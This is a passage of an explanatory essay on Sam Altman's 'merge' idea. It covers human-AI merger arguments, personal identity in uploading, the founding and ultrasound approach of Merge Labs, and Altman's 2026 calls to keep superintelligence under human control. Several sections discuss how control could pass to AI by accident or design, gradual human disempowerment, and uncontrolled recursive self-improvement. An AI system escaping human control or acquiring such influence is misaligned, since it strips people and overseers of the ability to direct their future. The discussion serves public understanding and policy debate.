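Elon Musk makes a narrower argument, that a faster link between brain and computer would keep people relevant. Someone with a phone can already look up an enormous amount of knowledge, but has to type and read to do it. With a fast enough link, that person might use a computer as easily as their own memory. Musk is probably right that a faster link would make people more capable. It is less clear that this would be enough to keep them relevant, and Erler and Müller note that the details of his plan are vague.

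### The slow half

A faster link between a brain and a machine leaves the brain unchanged. Suppose a decision takes one hour of human thought and nine hours of machine work. Even if the machine becomes infinitely fast, the decision still takes an hour, so the partnership can become at most ten times faster, however good the interface. An AI that needs no human thought has no such limit.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, puts a similar idea into a simple mathematical model. A brain has capacity Φ and the attached machine adds ΔΦ, which engineers can make as large as they like. But Kitamura assumes that any thinking that determines whether a person truly consents must happen in the brain. The brain must also handle all information passing between it and the machine, so that flow cannot exceed Φ. A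 better machine therefore does not raise the limit on how much a person can genuinely agree to. Because the model also has AI's ability growing exponentially, in proportion to e^(kt), a merged person can keep up with AI past a certain date only by letting the machine decide.

Kitamura's model contains no data, and its result follows almost directly from its assumption about consent. But that assumption is hard to reject for anyone who wants merged people to be in charge, and not just the machines attached to them. Kitamura's solution is to add brain organoids, which are brain tissue grown from stem cells, so that the biological half can grow too. He accepts that a large enough addition might change who the person is.

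A simpler reply is that people do not have to take part in every step. Ball imagines people directing AI assistants the way a chief executive directs a large company while reading very little of what it produces. This is a good reply, but it holds only if the assistants are honest and competent. It also describes managing AI rather than merging with it.

### Losing influence without a conflict

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without a rival species or a fight. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they rely on people. Companies need workers and customers, for example, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of the work and the thinking, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People may still vote and shop, but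 with less and less effect. This could happen without AI systems seeking power or coordinating with one another.

If this is right, Altman's remedy addresses the wrong problem. Even if every AI were a loyal member of somebody's team, people in general would still lose their influence. A weak merge might even speed up the loss, since each decision to hand a task to software can make sense on its own.

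A supporter of merging could reasonably reply that if people lose influence because institutions no longer need them, enhancements that make people useful again would help, whether or not AI is hostile. But the slow human half is again a problem, because institutions will need merged people only as long as that half adds something. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss AI delegates, which would represent people's interests in a world that moves too fast for them. A delegate is more like a lawyer than a merge, and the person it represents has to be able to trust it.

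The gradual story has weaknesses too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. That is a large assumption, because people who see their influence shrinking may use what remains to slow that progress, and institutions in trouble may be unable to keep paying for better AI.

### Would the merged person still be you?

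People could escape the limits of the slow human half of a merger by replacing it with something faster. But in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an excerpt in Nautilus magazine from her book *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you".

Whether she is right depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers disagree about. If you are essentially your brain and body, replacing the brain with chips kills you. You could survive in silicon if you are your memories and personality and they carry over. Some philosophers hold that there is no self to survive at all.

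Many transhumanists hold a version of the second view, called patternism, in which a person is a pattern of information processing that could run on different hardware. Schneider tests it with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the android, but he gets up from the scanner in his old body, still dying, while the android begins a life as Jake Sullivan. Both have the same pattern, but they cannot both be the man who walked in. Schneider concludes that having the same pattern is not enough to be the same person. If she is right, uploading would create a replacement without saving the original person.

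Gradual replacement seems to avoid this problem, since there are never two Jakes at once. Turner and Schneider imagine a product called Merge that moves a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They accept that chips might preserve a person if a person is essentially a set of memories and traits. They suggest that external devices could even strengthen that kind of identity, for example by keeping memories available to someone with Alzheimer's disease. But if a person is essentially a brain, slow replacement is no safer than quick replacement. Nobody knows how to test which theory is true, since the copy would remember being the customer and sincerely claim to be the same person either way.

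Schneider thinks a separate question, whether a chip can support consciousness, will be easier to answer. If surgeons replaced a part of the brain that supports conscious experience with a chip that couldn't support it, the patient should be able to report that something was missing.

Turner and Schneider want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements tell buyers about the dispute over identity, as drug companies disclose medical risks. Such disclosure seems sensible for implants that replace brain tissue, but it matters much less for electrodes that only read signals from an intact brain, and not at all for friendship with a chatbot. Schneider's objection therefore applies mainly to the most extreme forms of the merge, which are also the most likely to let people keep up with AI.

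### Is Altman's best case human extinction?

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, argues in two 2026 articles that Altman's best case would itself end humanity, and calls him a "pro-extinctionist". The charge depends on the inference in the Truthdig article that "one team" means everyone must become digital. That inference is weak, since teams can have very different members. Altman's 2016 remark about uploading makes the reading a fair guess about his hopes, but he did not argue for this in the essay.

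Torres also misreads Altman's argument. In The Nation, Torres writes that "by Altman's own account, we will be enslaved and then eliminated", and presents this as Altman's best case. In the essay, Altman describes fading away as the alternative to a merge, which he wants to avoid. He mentioned enslavement in the 2016 interview, when describing a future without any merge, not the fate of individuals who refuse to join one.

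"Extinction" also covers two very different outcomes. If uploading preserves the people who choose it, the biological species could end without anyone dying because of it. But if uploading only makes copies, as Schneider suspects, everyone who does it dies, and Torres's charge is much more serious. Many people would object to the end of biological humanity even if uploading killed no one, and Torres reasonably distinguishes technologies that help people as they are, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, from those that would turn them into something else.

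Torres is more persuasive on access. Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on, and predicts that billionaires will keep everyone else out. This is doubtful, since technology companies often make more money by selling to everyone. ChatGPT, for example, has 900 million weekly users, according to Torres's own article. But ownership would matter even if everyone had access. An uploaded person would depend on the hardware's owner to keep existing, and, as Torres points out, a mind that never ages could be imprisoned forever.

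The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticises "the assumption of scale", the idea that a merge would bring together ever more humans and machines. People might instead use the technology to merge with one another, so that fewer of them remain. The essay's examples come mostly from fiction, such as Grace Walker's novel *The Merge* (2025), in which a British government effectively forces pairs of people to share one body. Novels are not evidence that this will happen, but they show a difficulty with Altman's "one team". Members of a team are separate people who can still disagree, and a merge deep enough to make conflict impossible might leave only one of them.

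## What has Altman said and built since?

In March 2018, three months after "The Merge" appeared, Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Altman was one of 25 people who had paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join a waiting list for brain preservation at Nectome, a startup in Y Combinator's programme. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," Altman told Regalado. In a procedure that would be fatal, Nectome planned to pump embalming chemicals through a dying customer's brain so that future scientists might recover the customer's memories from the tissue.

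Altman's deposit was refundable and went to a company his own firm was backing, so it is weak evidence of what he would do. But it suggests that he still liked the idea of uploading, which he had left out of the essay. If Schneider is right that an upload is only a copy, buying one would also be a poor purchase.

Altman's later interest has been in devices for living users. He discussed thought-reading devices with the podcaster Joe Rogan in October 2023. According to Core Memory's January 2026 article *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, he had by then spent at least three years "talking up his secret chase" for a brain-computer interface that people could wear outside the head.

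### "The merge happens slowly"

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He used "singularity", a word he had described in 2017 as out of favour, for a gradual process.

The post mentions brain-computer interfaces only once. Altman says that by 2035 the world might go from a breakthrough in materials science one year to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" the next. He offers this as an example of how fast discoveries might come, and doesn't predict a date. He writes that many people will live much as before, but some will probably decide to "plug in".

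That makes the merge sound like a personal choice, whereas in 2017 Altman presented it as humanity's best hope of avoiding a conflict with machines. If people had to merge to survive, it would be alarming for most of them to carry on as before. Altman isn't alarmed, because in 2025 he relies on a different plan to keep people safe, one that doesn't include merging. He wants first to solve the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems learn and pursue what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

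In 2017 Altman cited addictive social media feeds as evidence that the merge had begun, but in 2025 he called them an example of misaligned AI because they serve people's short-term wishes by overriding their long-term ones. The newer description is better because it explains what is wrong with the feeds and doesn't suggest that people should want to be more closely connected to them.

Altman also wrote in 2025 that people have an advantage over AI because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. He meant this as reassurance about jobs. But if he is right, the humans on the merged team would have little natural concern for the machines, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's hope of a single caring team.

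### The founding of Merge Labs

In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Altman was helping to start a brain-interface company, Merge Labs, which aimed to raise $250 million, much of it from OpenAI's investment arm. Reporters linked the name to the 2017 essay. The company stayed silent for months, and *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025) still described it as a rumour at the end of October.

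When Merge Labs announced itself on 15 January 2026, it had raised $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the same figure and TechCrunch for $250 million. Either amount is very large for a seed round, the first major investment in a new company.

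The company has six co-founders. Mikhail Shapiro is a Caltech professor who develops ways to image and control cells deep inside the body. Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman had co-founded Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that builds ultrasound devices for the brain. Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig knew one another from Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, a global project to verify people's identities. The most detailed account of the company is by a Core Memory reporter who introduced Altman to Norman around September 2024.

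Blania told Core Memory that he had become convinced a device of this kind was "equally important as AGI itself", meaning artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can do most of what people can do. He thinks that people will need better imagination and understanding to get much out of AGI, and that an interface could provide both. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) similarly describes the company's mission as maximising "human ability, agency, and experience". Neither gives the reason from Altman's essay, that people must merge with a rival or fight it. Altman was the only co-founder who missed the meeting where the others explained their plans to Core Memory.

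### How the interface would work

Most brain-computer interfaces use electrodes. Neuralink's robot, for example, places them a few millimetres into the brain, where each picks up electrical signals from the nearest neurons. The signals are fast and clear, but they come from one small area. That may be enough for a paralysed person to move a cursor. Covering the whole brain this way would be much harder, because electrodes can damage tissue, and scars then weaken the signal.

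Merge Labs is exploring ultrasound, which is sound too high-pitched for people to hear. A device sends pulses into the body and builds an image from the echoes, as in a pregnancy scan. The pulses can travel many centimetres through soft tissue, so a single device might observe almost the entire brain. Norman says the device could still resolve details as small as a tenth of a millimetre.

Ultrasound alone doesn't show neurons firing. It can show changes in blood flow, because active neurons draw in more blood, but this response takes a second or more and spreads across many cells. Merge Labs therefore wants to alter the neurons so that ultrasound can detect their activity more directly:

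1. Neurons receive engineered proteins, probably through a gene therapy that instructs the cells to make them.
2. When a neuron becomes active, its proteins change the way they respond to sound.
3. An ultrasound device scans the brain and records where the echoes have changed.
4. AI software uses the pattern of changes to work out what the person intends.

Norman calls the proteins "molecular reporters". Neuroscientists already use fluorescent proteins in laboratory animals to see which cells are active, and Shapiro describes his work as the ultrasound version. Sound has the advantage of travelling much further through the brain than light does. Shapiro's laboratory has worked with gas vesicles, hollow, air-filled protein shells that some microbes use to float. Air reflects sound strongly, so the shells show up on an ultrasound scan.

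At Norman's figure for resolution, a tenth of a millimetre, a human brain of about 1.2 litres divides into 1.2 billion cubes. The brain contains about 86 billion neurons, so the average cube holds about 70. Even at full resolution, such a device would mostly measure small groups of neurons rather than single cells. It would still reach far more of the brain than Neuralink's first human implant, which has 1,024 electrodes.

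### What is missing

Merge Labs has not explained how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory's article assumes the company would use gene therapy, but points out that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough, and that making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Patients with severe paralysis might accept the risks of such a treatment, but healthy people who want a faster way to use ChatGPT have much less reason to.

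The founders also need an ultrasound device that is small and powerful enough. Their first version might sit on the dura, the membrane between the brain and the skull, which would require surgery. BCI Intel's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an entry in an online tracker of brain interfaces, describes the system as working from outside the skull, but that is the long-term hope. Even then, the altered neurons would remain after the wearer took the device off, which makes this a bigger commitment than the removable headsets Ball prefers.

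A full interface would need to change brain activity as well as read it. Shapiro says ultrasound could potentially change brain activity too, and that other researchers are working on this. An interface that only reads the brain would let a person send instructions to a computer by thought, instead of the typing Musk complains about, but the person would still have to see or hear the answer.

Merge Labs plans to begin with medical trials and offer the technology to everyone later. Blania expects the work to take "many years" and says that much of the scientific risk remains. BCI Intel lists the device at the research stage, with no published data from people. Investors have continued to back the general approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *'The pieces are finally in place'* that another company, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound and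 without surgery.

### OpenAI's investment in its chief executive's company

By January 2026 Altman was both chief executive of OpenAI and a co-founder of Merge Labs, in which OpenAI was investing. This is a clear conflict of interest, because OpenAI should want a low price for its share of the company and the founders should want a high one. OpenAI also promised to collaborate on AI models for Merge Labs' research, which would take staff and computers that OpenAI could use for other work.

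OpenAI addressed Altman's role only by listing him as a co-founder of Merge Labs "in a personal capacity", which means that he doesn't represent OpenAI there. This doesn't remove his influence over OpenAI's side of the deal. The announcement omits the size of the investment, who approved it, and whether Altman owns part of Merge Labs or took part in the decision.

OpenAI has its own reasons to invest. It expects brain interfaces to give people a natural way to use AI, and to need AI software that can interpret faint, noisy signals. OpenAI could supply that software if the technology works. The investment may therefore be sensible, but outsiders have no good way to check whether OpenAI would have invested on the same terms if someone else had founded the company.

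### People in control

While Merge Labs worked on its interface, Altman's public statements about the future focused increasingly on human control. On 1 May 2026 he said he wanted tools that augment people rather than replace them. In June OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* promised AI that increases people's capabilities and remains "subject to human control". By late August Altman was saying, in words TechRadar used as a headline, *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

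Altman has wanted to make people more capable since his earliest statements on the subject, but his emphasis on control is newer. He now recommends keeping a superintelligence permanently under human control, which is not very different from what he called enslaving it in the 2016 interview. The 2017 essay proposed that humans and machines form a single team, and a team doesn't usually need a rule that one group must always be in charge.

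In September Altman became more specific, telling the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train an AI system unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026). In early November he wrote on X that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should ultimately constrain progress in AI. Later that month Axios reported that AI leaders were arguing publicly over handing decisions to superintelligent machines, with Altman in favor of keeping humans in charge.

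He also told *The New York Times* on 18 November that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", and warned that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) summarises the interview. His warning about an accident is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' worry that humans could gradually lose influence than to his own essay's description of two species competing for dominance.

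Public distrust may be one reason for the change. In a podcast interview on 29 October, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, Altman said the AI industry had not explained well why the possible harms were worth it. He thought people were hearing about a future in which they would have no job and no control over their lives. He went further in an interview with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), released on 6 December. According to a Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he said the industry had in effect been offering people material wealth in exchange for their freedom, like "happy pets", and that this was the wrong goal as well as bad communication.

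### A limit that rises as people get smarter

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added on X that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks him for worrying about a technology his own company is racing to build. The mockery is partly fair, but a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals, which is a reason to want limits that bind everyone.

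In the a16z interview, Altman said he wasn't very confident things would go well for people if a laboratory started full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human help. He therefore wanted "common limits about how fast and how far" it may go, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. He said he regretted this conclusion and called himself a natural accelerationist, meaning someone who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Stanciuc understood him to want an agreement between AI laboratories, whereas Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, thought he wanted governments to impose the limit. The difference matters because laboratories can abandon a voluntary agreement as soon as one of them breaks it.

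In 2017 Altman wrote that this same process, in which AI helps to build better AI, "probably cannot be stopped". That doesn't strictly contradict his current view, since it may be possible to slow something that nobody can stop. But his 2017 argument, which he based on the laws of physics, gave people no reason to try to control the pace. He now thinks that the pace is worth controlling and that an agreement might work. This view is closer to his 2015 blog posts, in which he asked for regulation, than to "The Merge".

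Altman still believes in coordination, and he now has at least a proposal for others to agree on, which the essay lacked. OpenAI's *Our principles* also foresees periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other laboratories to solve serious problems before going further.

The merge may still have a place in this plan. Altman told a16z that the cap need not be "a forever limit because I think people will get smarter". Suppose the rule allowed AI to be at most *c* times as capable as people:

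AI capability ≤ *c* × human capability

With *c* fixed, AI could become twice as capable only after people did, so anything that improved human minds would allow better AI. In 2017 Altman wanted people to merge with machines because he thought nobody could hold the machines back. Under a rule like this, laboratories would hold them back until people caught up, and merging would be one way to catch up.

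Altman did not say he meant brain interfaces. People might also get smarter through education or ordinary use of AI, which would be a weak merge at most. If he did mean interfaces, his proposal would create another conflict of interest, because the whole AI industry would have a reason to want Merge Labs to succeed.

Such a limit would also need a measure of human and machine ability, and no single number captures either. According to Sanders, Altman wants the limit so that people can understand AI and predict what will happen, which suggests measuring how well they can do both. A device that lets people instruct a computer by thought would make them faster, but it wouldn't necessarily help them understand the computer's answers, so the added speed alone wouldn't make it safe to raise the limit.

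The timing is also awkward, because Blania expects Merge Labs to need many years, while OpenAI's research agents improved greatly within months. If the limit really depended on human capabilities, AI progress might have to nearly stop until the interfaces were ready. Altman and Brockman write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they presumably have a looser limit in mind, or expect people to improve much sooner by some other means.
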